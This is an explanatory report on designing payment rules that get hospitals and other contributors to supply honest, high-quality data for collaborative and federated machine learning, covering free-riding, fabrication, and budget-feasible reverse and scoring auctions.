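# Paying for Honest, High-Quality Data in Collaborative Machine Learning

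## What contributors can hide and what a payment rule must achieve

In collaborative machine learning, several data owners jointly train one model. Some pool their data. Others use federated learning, in which owners keep their raw data and share only model updates. Google introduced federated learning in 2016, and it appeals most to fields like health care and finance, where privacy rules tend to prevent organizations from sharing records. *Securing Federated Learning With Blockchain in the Medical Field* describes a typical round. A central server sends every participant a copy of the model. Each participant trains the copy on its own records and returns the changed parameters. The server then combines these into a new shared model for the next round.

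A better shared model may not be enough incentive to contribute good data, because data costs money to gather, is hard for outsiders to judge, and is easy to copy or invent. A self-interested participant may let others do the collecting or submit fake data. Economists and computer scientists have therefore designed payment rules meant to make accurate, honest contribution the most profitable choice. The payment can be money or the model itself.

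As a running example, suppose eight hospitals want to train a shared model that reads breast ultrasound scans. Each hospital is a contributor, meaning a party that supplies data or updates. An organiser, such as a research consortium's office, runs the server and distributes any payments. *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy for Ultrasound Breast Cancer Classification* simulated nearly the same setup, with eight hospitals holding between 847 and 3,247 images each. The researchers expected the small hospitals to gain most from joining and the largest perhaps to gain little, though they ran no comparison with hospitals training alone. If they are right, the hospital whose scans the others need most has the least reason to join. Governments are building similar systems too. India launched a platform in February 2026 on which developers train health models on site and take away only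 the model weights, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission* (2026).

### Four things a hospital can hide

A hospital knows what a usable scan costs it, but the organiser does not. The cost includes staff time and, in Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian's *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (2026), preprocessing and losses from privacy concerns, which nobody outside the hospital can audit. If the organiser simply asks, a hospital whose real cost is $3 a scan has an incentive to answer $5.

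The amount of data is also private, at least in federated learning, where the organiser never sees the records and must rely on each hospital to report how many it has. Tu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning*, describe self-reporting as "the most straight-forward way" to measure contribution, but it lets a hospital misstate its count. The count affects the model as well as the payment. Standard averaging weights each hospital's update by its number of records, so a hospital that claims 6,000 scans when it has 2,000 pulls the shared model towards its own patients.

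Contributors can also hide the quality of their data. Two hospitals may each send 2,000 labelled scans, one set confirmed by biopsy and the other labelled by a tired trainee, and counting the scans would not reveal the difference. Contributors can also send poor data without acting in bad faith. Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026) point out in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* that contributors under stricter privacy requirements add more noise to what they send.

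Finally, contributors may fabricate data. *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, 2023) describes a contributor who collects a small dataset, fits a statistical model to it, and draws as many extra records from the model as needed. In federated learning, contributors can fake model updates. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025) lists several ways to do this. A contributor can return the shared model unchanged, add a little noise to make the copying harder to spot, or subtract two successive versions of the shared model and submit the difference as the result of training. Training usually still converges, but to a worse model.

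A hospital that lies about its cost makes the model more expensive, but one that lies about how much data it has, how good the data is or whether it is real makes the model worse for everyone, and the organiser may not find out until someone uses the model.

### The terms

A payment rule is *truthful* if no contributor expects to gain by misreporting. Some rules are truthful whatever the other contributors do. For example, if the organiser pays a winning hospital an amount that its own bid cannot change, a hospital whose real cost is $3 can safely bid $3 whatever the other seven bid. Other rules offer only a *truthful equilibrium*, in which each contributor does best by being honest provided all the others are honest. Suppose the organiser pays each hospital according to how closely its scans resemble everyone else's. Sending real scans then earns a hospital the most if the other seven also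 send real scans, but may not if they don't.

*Individual rationality* means that no contributor ends up worse off by taking part than by staying out. If a hospital could train a model alone that is worth 0.65 to it, it must get at least 0.65 from the scheme. Authors disagree about what staying out is worth. Tu and colleagues require only that a participant's benefit not be negative. Alkarmi and colleagues compare taking part with the best the contributor could do by training on its own data, and they show that this condition is at least as strict. It is much stricter for a hospital with a large archive, so whether a scheme counts as individually rational can depend on the definition used.

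A rule is *budget feasible* if total payments never exceed a sum fixed in advance. An Indian scheme that pays hospitals for digital health records meets this condition by cutting all claims in the same proportion when money runs short. Under the National Health Authority's *Operational Guidelines for Digital Health Incentivization Scheme (DHIS)* (2023), if hospitals claim 100 million rupees and only 10 million remain, each hospital gets a tenth of its claim.

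A rule is *budget balanced* if the money paid out equals the money paid in, so the scheme needs no outside subsidy. For example, five hospitals that contribute little might each pay in $6,000, and the three that contribute most would share the $30,000. The literature uses "budget balance" and "budget feasibility" inconsistently. Tu and colleagues, for instance, use "budget balance" for a cap on spending, which this report calls budget feasibility.

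### Why sharing the model is not enough

The simplest scheme involves no money. Every hospital contributes what it likes, and every hospital receives the finished model. This is attractive partly because, as Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2026) note in *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms*, hospitals may face legal limits on selling patient records. They also observe that existing data costs nothing to pass on, so the group does best when everyone can use all of it. The difficulty arises earlier, when each hospital decides how much data to collect, expecting everyone to share.

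Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, worked out how bad this gets. They take the accuracy of a model trained on m records to be

a − 2·√(k/m)

or zero where the expression is negative. Here a is the accuracy that unlimited data would give and k measures the difficulty of the task. They simplified the formula from a standard guarantee in learning theory, and did not fit it to any real model. Still, it has the right general shape, in that every extra record helps, and helps less than the one before. Each record costs c, in the same units as accuracy, so a hospital training alone has a net benefit of

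a − 2·√(k/m) − c·m.

One more record raises accuracy by about √k / m^(3/2). The hospital should keep collecting until that gain has fallen to c, and solving for m gives

m* = k^(1/3) · c^(−2/3).

If a = 0.95, k = 100 and c = 0.00001, so that a thousand records cost as much as one percentage point of accuracy is worth, the lone hospital gathers 10,000 records. Its model reaches an accuracy of 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, the records cost 0.10, and the net benefit is 0.65.

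The same formulas show when a hospital is better off collecting no data. At m* the shortfall in accuracy is 2·(kc)^(1/3) and the cost is (kc)^(1/3), so the net benefit is a − 3·(kc)^(1/3). This is positive only if c is below a³/(27k), which is about 0.00032 here. Karimireddy and colleagues print the cutoff as a³/(3k), which is nine times higher and contradicts their own formulas. At a cost of 0.001 per record, which their cutoff would allow, a hospital that collects any data can do no better than spend 0.46 on a model with an accuracy of 0.02.

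Suppose a second, identical hospital joins, and both will get the final model. The pool already holds 10,000 records. The next record would raise accuracy by 0.00001 and cost 0.00001 to collect, and each record after that would be worth less than it costs. If the newcomer collected another 1,000 records, accuracy would rise from 0.750 to 0.759, a gain of about 0.009 at a cost of 0.010. So it collects nothing and gets a net benefit of 0.75 from the model, while the hospital that collected the data gets 0.65. The two could also collect 5,000 records each, and neither would then want to change. Either way, the pool stops at 10,000 records and the model is no better than one hospital could have made alone.

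With eight identical hospitals the waste is larger. A record now helps eight models, so for the group it is worth collecting until eight times the gain equals c, which happens at 40,000 records. If each hospital gathered 5,000, accuracy would be 0.85 and each would have a net benefit of 0.80. But if one hospital collected nothing while the other seven continued, it would still receive a model with an accuracy of 0.843, and its net benefit would be the full 0.843. Each hospital therefore has an incentive to stop collecting, and the total falls back to 10,000 records.

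Karimireddy and colleagues prove the general version and call it catastrophic free-riding, where free-riding means benefiting from the shared model while contributing little or nothing. When costs differ, only the hospital with the lowest cost collects any data, and it collects exactly as much as it would have alone. That hospital stops when one more record is worth no more than it costs to collect. Every other hospital has a higher cost, so for them the next record is worth less than it costs. Shared training still satisfies individual rationality, because no hospital ever receives a model worse than its own data would give, so individual rationality does not rule out free-riding.

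The problem gets worse when the task is too expensive for anyone to attempt alone, which is where collaboration should matter most. If each record costs 0.00125, a lone hospital would lose by collecting data. Eight hospitals that gathered 200 records each would get an accuracy of 0.45 at a cost of 0.25 each, so all would come out ahead. But each would do better still by collecting less, and they would cut back until the pool was too small to train a model and nobody collected anything. Karimireddy and colleagues state that this failure occurs at every cost above the cutoff, which is slightly too strong. At 0.0004 per record, two hospitals with about 430 records each would both keep collecting, because neither half is enough for a usable model and each would lose by stopping.

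The result assumes that hospitals care only about their own accuracy and costs, and that every record is real and as good as any other. Karimireddy and colleagues call the interchangeability of records a significant limitation, but relaxing it has limited benefit. Alkarmi and colleagues weight one contributor's data by how useful it is to another. If a scan from one hospital is worth only half as much to a second hospital as one of its own, because their patients differ, the formula above leads each of the two hospitals to gather about 6,700 records. Both now do some work, but each still stops when it has the equivalent of 10,000 records of its own. The hospitals save some money, but accuracy stays at 0.75, so patients don't benefit.

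One remedy is to give a weaker model to a hospital that contributed less. The more obvious one is to pay for the data.

### Why a price per record is not enough

Suppose the organiser pays $4 for every scan, and a real scan costs $3 to produce. A hospital that sends 2,000 real scans clears $2,000, while one that sends 2,000 invented scans clears $8,000. At $10 a scan, the honest hospital clears $14,000 and the dishonest one $20,000. No price per scan will close the $6,000 gap, because it is the cost of the work the dishonest hospital skipped.

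This problem is familiar outside machine learning. In the early 2000s Gavi, the alliance that funds vaccines in poorer countries, paid governments $20 for each additional child they reported as immunised. Researchers then compared the reports with independent surveys (University of Washington, *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate*, 2008). Governments had reported 13.9 million additional children, but the surveys found 7.4 million. Gavi had paid $290 million, when the survey figures justified $150 million. One of the researchers, Stephen Lim, said that they did not know exactly why the figures differed. Sloppy clinic records or pressure from supervisors could produce such a gap, and eight countries had reported too few children. But the gaps began to widen at about the time the money arrived. *The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur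 and Glassman, 2015) attributes the discrepancy to governments misreporting to donors.

Even so, the money was not wasted. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* used household surveys, which did not affect governments' payments, and estimated that Gavi's support raised coverage of the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine by about 8 percentage points. But paying per reported unit seems to have left Gavi unable to tell what it was buying. *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification* (McQueston, 2014) reported that the scheme was defunct and that Gavi was moving to better verification.

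India's record scheme shows how an organiser can limit false claims while still paying per record. OpenGov Asia gives the original rate as 20 rupees for each digital record a hospital links to a patient's health account, above a threshold of 50 records per bed per month. The National Health Authority counts at most one record a day and five a month for each patient at any one hospital, and reserves the right to review claims for fraud. The caps limit how much a hospital can claim on one patient's account, but they cannot establish that a record describes something that happened. The threshold also depends on bed numbers that hospitals report themselves, though the guidelines allow for checks. A hospital with 100 beds and 8,000 records earns 60,000 rupees for the month, but would earn 80,000 if it reported only 80 beds. By June 2026 the government had paid hospitals more than 1.07 billion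 rupees under the scheme, according to the Press Information Bureau. The scheme is meant to get hospitals onto the digital network, so the existence of a record matters a lot, but records used to train a diagnostic model must also be true.

A quota works no better than a price. Suppose the organiser gives the pooled scans only to hospitals that submit at least 2,000 of their own. Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy describe the obvious way to cheat, which is to submit 2,000 fakes, collect everyone else's data, and leave the fakes out when training one's own model. Only the cheating hospital knows which records to discard, so the fakes harm only the others. A simple plausibility check will not catch a hospital that gathered 50 real scans and modelled the other 1,950 on them, and generative models have made this kind of fabrication much easier.

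At the other extreme, the organiser can pay a flat fee. Chen, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*, remark that a constant payment is trivially truthful, since no report can change it. A fee of $10,000 per hospital is therefore truthful whatever the other hospitals do. It is also individually rational for any hospital that already has its scans on file, and budget feasible for an organiser with $80,000. But a rule that meets all these conditions can still be useless, as this one is, because it gives no hospital a reason to collect more scans or check labels.

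A flat fee removes the temptation to fabricate data, but also the incentive to collect it. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calls the missing property "more data is better", meaning that a contributor who honestly submits a larger real dataset should expect a strictly larger reward. Paying by quantity has this property but invites fabrication. It is hard to reward larger datasets without encouraging fabrication because the organiser usually has no independent knowledge of what real data looks like. An organiser with that knowledge would have little need for the hospitals' data.

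Researchers have proposed several ways round this, and in each of them the organiser still has to take something on trust.

| Payment rule | What it deals with | What the organiser must still rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse auction, in which hospitals bid the price they ask | Hidden cost | The data being as described |
| Reverse auction that also scores quality | Hidden cost and quality | A sound measure of quality |
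| Shapley value, a hospital's average added value over all the orders in which hospitals could join | Hidden amount and quality | A sound way to value data, and no copies |
| Score on a hidden test set | Hidden quality, invented data | Test data that is correct and stays secret |
| Comparison with other contributors' data | Hidden amount and quality, invented data | Honesty among the other contributors |
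| A better model for those who contribute more | Hidden amount, free-riding | Real records, in the simpler versions |

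## Reverse auctions when only the cost of the data is hidden

In a reverse auction, each hospital bids the price it wants for its data, and the organiser chooses among the bids. Suppose five of the eight hospitals hold datasets that are real, correctly labelled and equally useful. The organiser knows this, but not how much each dataset costs its owner to supply. The true costs, in thousands of dollars, are 10, 12, 18, 26 and 45, and the organiser has 90 to spend. If it knew the costs, it could pay each hospital exactly its cost and buy the four cheapest datasets for 66. The remaining 24 would not cover the fifth.

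Each hospital submits a sealed bid, and the organiser picks winners by a rule it announced beforehand. The winners hand over their data and receive a payment, while the losers keep their data and get nothing. The hard part is deciding how to pick the winners and how much to pay them.

### Why winners should not receive their own bids

The natural rule is to pay the winner its bid, which gives hospitals a reason to bid above their costs. A hospital with a cost of 10 makes nothing by bidding 10. If it expects to win with a bid of 25, it will bid 25 and keep the other 15. The other hospitals reason the same way, so each bid depends on what the hospital thinks it can get and doesn't reveal what its data costs. Some hospitals will guess wrong. If the hospital with a cost of 10 bids 27 and one with a cost of 26 bids 26.5, the organiser may buy the expensive dataset and leave the cheap one unused.

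A buyer can still get reasonable value by paying winners their bids. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 proof for the case where the values of the datasets add up. If λ is the largest single cost as a share of the budget, then in equilibrium the buyer gets at least (1 − λ)/(2 − λ) of the best value it could have had. That is at least about 47% if no dataset costs more than a tenth of the budget. But to reach an equilibrium, the hospitals have to predict one another's bids, and a hospital that sells its scans only once has little chance to learn how.

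### Critical payments

The alternative is to pay each winner an amount that its own bid cannot change. The *critical payment* is the highest bid with which a winner would still have won. *Budget Feasible Mechanisms* (Singer, 2010) relies on a theorem by Roger Myerson, who showed in 1981 that an auction of this kind is truthful, whatever the other sellers bid, if and only if it meets two conditions. The choice rule must be *monotone*, meaning that a hospital that wins with one bid would also win with any lower bid, and each winner must receive its critical payment.

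Suppose that, given the other bids, a hospital wins with any bid up to 26, is paid 26 if it wins, and loses with any higher bid. If its cost is 18, an honest bid wins and earns a profit of 8. Any other winning bid earns the same profit, and a losing bid earns nothing. If its cost is 30, an honest bid loses. The hospital could win by bidding 26 or less, but it would be paid 4 less than its cost. So it never gains by lying, and it doesn't need to know anything about the other bids to decide what to bid.

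An auction that breaks either condition gives some hospital a reason to lie. If two winning bids led to different payments, a hospital would submit the one with the higher payment. Suppose instead that a hospital would win with a bid of 20 but lose with a bid of 15. The organiser must pay at least 20 for the winning bid, or a hospital whose cost is 20 would lose money by taking part. A hospital whose cost is 15 would then bid 20 and make a profit of at least 5.

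### The proportional-share rule

A budget makes this harder because it has to cover the critical payments, which are usually higher than the bids. Singer gives an example in which the standard efficient auction pays each winner the whole budget.

For equally useful datasets, Singer's solution is simple. The organiser sorts the bids from lowest to highest, c₁ ≤ c₂ ≤ …, and finds the largest k for which

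c_k ≤ B/k,

where B is the budget. The k lowest bidders win, and each receives

min(B/k, c_(k+1)).

In other words, a hospital wins only if its bid is no more than an equal share of the budget, split between itself and every cheaper hospital. In the example:

| k | k-th lowest bid | 90/k | Within the share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90 | Yes |
| 2 | 12 | 45 | Yes |
| 3 | 18 | 30 | Yes |
| 4 | 26 | 22.5 | No |
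| 5 | 45 | 18 | No |

Three hospitals win. Each receives the smaller of 30 and 26, so the organiser pays 78 in total and has 12 left. If it had known the costs, it would have bought four datasets.

The third hospital's critical payment is 26. If it bids 25 instead of 18, it is still third and its bid is below 30, so it still receives 26. If it bids 27, it drops to fourth place, behind the hospital that bid 26, and loses because a fourth-place bid must be 22.5 or less to win.

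The total can't exceed the budget, since k winners receive at most B/k each. The payment also has to depend on the next bid, because paying every winner B/k would break truthfulness. Suppose the third hospital's cost were 25 instead of 18, and each winner received B/k, or 30. The hospital with a cost of 26 could then bid 24, take third place and make a profit of 4. Under Singer's rule it would receive only 25, and lose 1.

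Singer proved that the rule always buys at least half as many datasets as an organiser who knew every cost could buy with the same budget. Suppose such an organiser could afford ten datasets. The six datasets from the fifth to the tenth cheapest together cost at most B, so the fifth cheapest costs at most B/6. That is below B/5, so at least five hospitals win.

No deterministic truthful rule can guarantee more than half the value of the best set of datasets the budget could cover. Suppose two hospitals have equally valuable data, each has a cost of 46, and the budget is 90. The organiser can afford only one, and a rule with any guarantee must pick one, say hospital A. Now suppose A's cost is 1 instead, so both datasets together cost 47, which is within the budget. Because the rule is monotone, A still wins, and because it would have won at 46, its critical payment is at least 46. That leaves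 the organiser at most 44, which isn't enough to cover the other hospital's cost.

The organiser can also do without bids. Anagnostides and colleagues study a rule that divides the budget according to how much value would be lost if each participant left, and lets the hospitals decide whether to join. If the datasets are equally useful, everyone who joins gets an equal share. In the example, the three cheapest hospitals join and receive 30 each. The fourth stays out because four participants would get only 22.5 each, which is less than its cost. The organiser buys the same three datasets as in the auction, but pays 90 instead of 78. In general, the equilibria reach about half the best possible value when each cost is a small part of the budget, and no deterministic payment rule that ignores costs can guarantee more. The organiser doesn't have to trust any bids, but the hospitals have to work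 out who else will join.

### When datasets differ in value or overlap

If datasets differ in value but the values add up, the organiser can rank hospitals by value per dollar instead. Chen, Gravin and Lu (2010), in *On the Approximability of Budget Feasible Mechanisms*, proved that no deterministic truthful rule can guarantee more than 1/(1 + √2) of the best possible value, about 41%, and no randomised one can guarantee more than half. Gravin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Budget-Feasible Mechanisms for Additive Valuations*, found a randomised rule that guarantees half and a deterministic one that guarantees a third. Under both rules, the organiser first drops the hospitals with the lowest value per dollar and then makes take-it-or-leave-it offers to the rest.

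Values often don't add up, because datasets overlap. A valuation function is *submodular* if it has diminishing returns, so that a dataset adds at least as much to a small collection as to a larger one that contains it. Suppose the organiser has 90 to spend and wants to cover as many patients as possible:

- Hospital A has scans of 600 patients, at a cost of 24.
- Hospital B has scans of 500 patients, at a cost of 25, but A has already scanned 300 of them.
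- Hospital C has scans of 300 patients whom nobody else has scanned, at a cost of 20.

The organiser picks the hospital that adds the most patients per dollar, then recalculates and picks again. It picks A first. B would now add only 200 patients, so it considers C next. A hospital wins only if its bid is no more than the budget times its share of the value collected so far, including its own. C's limit is 90 × 300/900 = 30, and its bid is within that, so it wins. B's limit is 90 × 200/1,100, or about 16, and its bid is higher, so it loses even though it has more patients than C.

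The payments are harder to work out, because what a hospital adds depends on its place in the order, and its place depends on its own bid. If A bid 31, B would go first, and A would add only 300 patients. So Singer's mechanism calculates the order without A, finds the highest bid with which A could have won at each place, and pays A the largest of these. This is 30, because with any higher bid A would fall behind B and lose.

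These critical payments can add up to more than the budget. To prevent this, Singer chooses winners as if the budget were about 6% of its real size, then tosses a coin to select either that group or the single most valuable contributor. The result is truthful and budget feasible, but it guarantees less than 1% of the best possible value.

Chen, Gravin and Lu later raised the guarantee to about 1/8. *Deterministic Budget-Feasible Clock Auctions* (Balkanski, Garimidi and colleagues, 2021) raised it to 1/4.75 with an auction in which the organiser keeps lowering its offers until they fit the budget. A hospital only decides whether to stay or leave at each offer, so it never has to state its cost, and it can easily see that leaving early or staying too long won't help. Anagnostides and colleagues report that the best current guarantee is 1/3.798, from a 2025 paper by Han and Lu.

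All of this assumes that extra data never does harm. If it can, for instance because one hospital's scanner is badly calibrated, the guarantees are weaker. *Budget-Feasible Mechanisms for Submodular Welfare Maximization in Procurement Auctions* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) improved the deterministic guarantee for that case from 1/64 to about 1/19.

| How datasets combine | Best guarantee so far | Proven upper limit |
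|---|---|---|
| Equally useful | 1/2 | 1/2 without randomness |
| Different values that add up | 1/2 with randomness, 1/3 without | 1/2 with randomness, 41% without |
| Diminishing returns, extra data never harmful | 1/3.798 | As above |
| Diminishing returns, extra data may be harmful | 1/9.742 with randomness, about 1/19 without | As above |

These are worst cases, and a typical auction should do better. The auction in the example above bought three of a possible four datasets. The guarantees improve when each contributor's cost is small compared with the budget. *Mechanism Design for Crowdsourcing* (Anari, Goel and Nikzad, 2014) then reaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, when the total value is the sum of the datasets' individual values. Costs might be small enough when an organiser buys from thousands of phone owners, but probably not when it buys from eight hospitals.

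Sometimes the organiser must also decide how many records to buy. Hu, Wainwright and Bates (2026), in *Buying Data of Unknown Quality*, begin with a case in which the buyer knows how noisy each seller's data is and buys from just one seller. It multiplies each seller's price per record by the variance of its data, and picks the lowest score. If hospital A asks $3 with a variance of 4 and hospital B asks $2 with a variance of 9, the scores are 12 and 18, and A wins. The buyer pays A the price at which its score would equal B's, which is 18/4 = $4.50 a record. It also bases the number of records on B's score. A's bid therefore changes neither the price nor the quantity, and A has no reason to lie. (Things get harder when the sellers know the variance and the buyer doesn't.)

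### Cheap data may be unrepresentative

We have assumed so far that the price of a dataset doesn't depend on its contents. With medical records it often does, because people with a serious illness may have more to lose from disclosure and so ask for more.

Suppose 1,000 patients each have one record to sell. The 800 who are well would sell for $5, and the 200 who are ill would sell for $20. The organiser has $8,000 and wants to know what fraction of the patients are ill. Under the proportional-share rule, the 800 well patients win, because $5 is below the $10 each would get from an equal split of the budget. An ill patient would be the 801st winner, and an equal split among 801 is far below $20. So the organiser pays $10 each for 800 records and concludes that nobody is ill, when the true figure is 20%. The auction is truthful, stays within the budget and buys 80% of the records, but its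 result is useless because every record comes from a well patient.

The remedy is to give every patient some chance of selling, then correct for the different chances. The organiser asks each patient for a price, then draws a secret price for that patient, which is $20 with probability 1/4 and $5 otherwise. If the patient asked for no more than the secret price, the organiser buys the record at the secret price.

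Well patients always sell. Ill patients sell a quarter of the time, so the organiser expects about 50 of their records. A simple count would give 50 out of 850, or about 6%. Because each ill patient had a one in four chance of selling, the organiser instead counts each of their records four times. This gives 200 out of 1,000 patients, the correct 20%. Statisticians call this *inverse-probability weighting*. The expected cost is $7,000 for the well patients and $1,000 for the ill ones, the same $8,000 as before. The estimate is right on average, but it is noisier because the number of ill patients who sell varies from one run to the next. It will typically be off by two or three percentage points.

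The well patients receive $8.75 on average, although they would have sold for $5. The extra $3.75 keeps them honest. If they received only $5, they would do better to ask for $20, which would give them a one in four chance of a $15 profit.

In *Conducting Truthful Surveys, Cheaply*, Aaron Roth and Grant Schoenebeck (2012) worked out how to choose the probabilities to get the most precise unbiased estimate for a given budget, assuming that the organiser knows how costs are distributed in the population. In *Optimal Data Acquisition for Statistical Estimation*, Chen, Immorlica, Lucier, Syrgkanis and Ziani (2018) allow for any relationship between cost and data, and choose the probabilities that do best in the worst case. They also cover regression, provided that costs depend only on the outcome variable.

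Both approaches have limits that matter for medical data. They keep to the budget only on average, so neither is strictly budget feasible. Both assume that patients can lie about their price but not about their record. Weighting also can't correct for people who would never sell. If 50 of the 200 ill patients refused at any price, the organiser would estimate 15% instead of 20% and couldn't detect the error from the data.

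*Low-Cost Learning via Active Data Procurement* (Abernethy, Chen, Ho and Waggoner, 2015) extends the idea to training a model on records that arrive one at a time. The organiser offers each contributor a random price, and tends to offer more for records that would change the current model a lot. When it buys a record, it divides the model update by the probability of purchase, to correct for some records being less likely to be bought than others. The bound on the excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/√B, where B is the budget, so four times the budget halves the bound.

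A cruder approach is to limit how much the organiser buys from any one group. *CARE* (Liu, Chan and colleagues, 2025) adapts the proportional-share rule to federated learning and caps the number of contributors from each data source. It ranks contributors by bid divided by a reputation score, which stands in for quality, and lets several organisers, such as hospitals with a common purpose, pool their budgets. The caps stop a single cheap source from filling the training set, but they don't undo bias within a group. The mechanism guarantees a third of the best total reputation if all scores are equal, but only a twelfth if the highest is ten times the lowest.

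### Contributors who arrive one at a time

Phone owners and clinics may join at any time, and an organiser that waited for all the bids might never start training. It can instead make each newcomer a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A contributor can't affect its own offer, so it should accept any price above its cost.

The organiser then has to guess the right price. Suppose it guesses that its budget of 90 can buy four of the five equally useful datasets, and offers 22.5 for each. The three cheapest hospitals accept, whatever order they arrive in. If it guesses eight, it offers 11.25 and only one hospital accepts. If it guesses two, it offers 45, all five hospitals are willing to sell, and the first two to arrive use up the budget.

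Charalampopoulos, Fotakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Competitive Posted-Price Mechanism for Online Budget-Feasible Auctions*, proved that no fixed guess works well for large numbers of contributors. They also gave the first method that adjusts the guess and guarantees a constant share of the best value under diminishing returns. Charalampopoulos, Fotakis and Tolias (2026), in *Repeated Descent*, simplified the method. The organiser starts with low offers, doubles them until it has collected a set amount of value, and then goes back to low offers. This guarantees 1/1,046 of the best value, at least 200 times the previous guarantee. The result answers a theoretical question, but the guarantee is still too small to be a reason to use the method. The proof also assumes that contributors arrive in random order, so they cannot choose when to turn up.

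Zhang, Wu and Pan (2022), in *Online Auction-Based Incentive Mechanism Design for Horizontal Federated Learning with Budget Constraint*, let contributors delay their arrival. Training runs for a fixed number of rounds, and the organiser picks the first participants with the proportional-share rule. The organiser splits all contributors into two groups using a scrambled version of their identity numbers. In each later round, it uses the bids in one group to set the price for the other, so that contributors' bids don't affect their own price. For every remaining round, contributors receive the price multiplied by their reputation score. If the price later rises, those who have already joined get the increase too, so contributors gain nothing by waiting for a higher price.

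For example, suppose training lasts ten rounds and a contributor with a reputation of 1 joins in round four at a price of 3. It will receive 7 × 3 = 21. If the price rises to 4 in round six, it gets 1 more for each of the five remaining rounds, for a total of 26. But each group has only half the budget, and if only 2 is left for the increase, the contributor gets 23. Zhang and colleagues therefore prove truthfulness about cost and arrival time only for the case where enough money remains. Organisers with tight budgets, who most need the auction, may not meet this condition.

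The simulations had 30 contributors, half of whom had perfectly labelled data, and those with worse labels tended to bid less. Under the new auction, every contributor chosen for one image task and 94% of those chosen for the other had perfect labels. When the lowest bidders were chosen instead, 33% had perfect labels. The contributors followed fixed bidding formulas and did not try to cheat, so the simulations show that reputation scores help keep out cheap, badly labelled data, but don't test whether the auction keeps contributors honest.

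### When unspent money has value

Nearly all of this work assumes that the organiser wants as much data as the budget will buy. In *From Welfare to Utility*, Eden, Goldner and colleagues (2026) point out that an organiser can often use leftover money for something else. They study *buyer utility*, the value of the data minus the payments.

This can change how much the organiser should buy. Suppose each of the five datasets is worth 28 to the organiser. Under the proportional-share rule, it buys three for 78 and is 6 better off. If it had decided in advance to buy only two, it would have paid each winner the third-lowest bid, 18, and been 20 better off.

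Eden and colleagues prove that if the organiser knows nothing about the likely costs, no rule can guarantee any fixed share of the best utility, even with a single seller. Whatever price the organiser offers, the seller's cost might be slightly higher, and a worthwhile deal would be lost. An organiser that knows the distribution of costs can do better. Suppose a hospital's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 40, and its dataset is worth 28 to the organiser. An offer of p succeeds with probability p/40 and leaves a gain of 28 − p, so the best offer is 14. The hospital will refuse it 65% of the time, even though a deal would have benefited both sides whenever its cost was between 14 and 28. For several sellers and a strict budget, Eden and colleagues give a simple set of posted prices that achieves at least a fifth of the best expected utility.

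They also consider *welfare*, the value of the data minus what it costs the sellers to provide. Payments are left out because they only move money between the parties. Here the organiser needs no knowledge of costs, and Eden and colleagues guarantee about 29% of the best possible welfare when the values of different sellers' data add up. Cui and colleagues cover diminishing returns, but with a weaker guarantee. The welfare achieved is at least 0.0877 times the value of the best collection, minus the full cost of that collection and a small error term. If the best collection is worth less than about 11 times what it costs, this lower bound is negative, so the guarantee is empty.

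## Reverse auctions when the quality of the data is also hidden

Most of the auctions above work only if the organiser knows how good each dataset is. Suppose it doesn't, and it needs one supplier of labelled scans. Hospital A pays a second radiologist to check every label, which brings its cost to $3 a scan. Hospital B checks some of its labels, and its scans cost $2 each. Hospital C checks none, and its scans cost $1 each. If the organiser could tell the scans apart, it would value one from A at $7, one from B at $4 and one from C at $1.50.

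In a price auction, C wins and receives B's bid of $2. All three hospitals bid honestly, yet the organiser pays $2 for a scan worth $1.50 and turns down one worth $7 that costs only $3. Checking labels costs money, so a careful hospital has to bid more, and a price auction tends to reject it.

### Scoring auctions

In a scoring auction, each hospital offers a quality q as well as a price p. The organiser announces beforehand what each level of quality is worth to it, s(q), and ranks the offers by

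score = s(q) − p.

| Hospital | Value of a scan | Price asked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $7.00 | $3 | 4.0 |
| B | $4.00 | $2 | 2.0 |
| C | $1.50 | $1 | 0.5 |

A wins and is paid 7 − 2 = $5, the price that would lower its score to the runner-up's. A would have won with any price up to $5, so this is its critical payment, and it gains nothing by misstating its cost.

The auction also gives hospitals a reason to choose the right quality. To reach a score of S with quality q, a hospital must ask for s(q) − S. If that quality costs it c(q), its profit is s(q) − c(q) − S, so the best q is the one with the largest gap between value and cost, whatever score the hospital is aiming for. B should match A's quality if doing so costs another $1.50 a scan, because each scan would be worth $3 more, but not if it costs $4.

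But this relies on hospitals delivering the quality they offer. If C claims that its scans are as good as A's, its score is 7 − 1 = 6. It beats A, receives 7 − 4 = $3 a scan, and makes a profit of $2 on each, although the scans are worth half what the organiser paid.

### Scoring auctions in federated learning

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *FMore*, ran a scoring auction in every round of federated learning. The organiser broadcasts the scoring rule. Each device then bids a price and states how much data, bandwidth or computing power it will provide, and the devices with the highest scores win. Winners receive their own bids, so they have a reason to ask for more than their costs. The economist Yeon-Koo Che had already worked out how much more, for an auction with one winner:

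p = c(q, θ) + ∫ c_θ(q(t), t) · [(1 − F(t)) / (1 − F(θ))]^(N−1) dt,

where t runs from θ to its highest possible value. Here θ measures how inefficient the bidder is, F is the distribution of θ among bidders, N is the number of bidders, and c_θ is the rate at which cost rises with θ. The integral is the bidder's profit if it wins, and it shrinks as more bidders join. Suppose a quality of q is worth q to the organiser and costs θq²/2, and θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 2. The most efficient bidder then supplies a quality of 1, which costs it 0.50. It asks for about 0.65 against one rival and 0.54 against nine.

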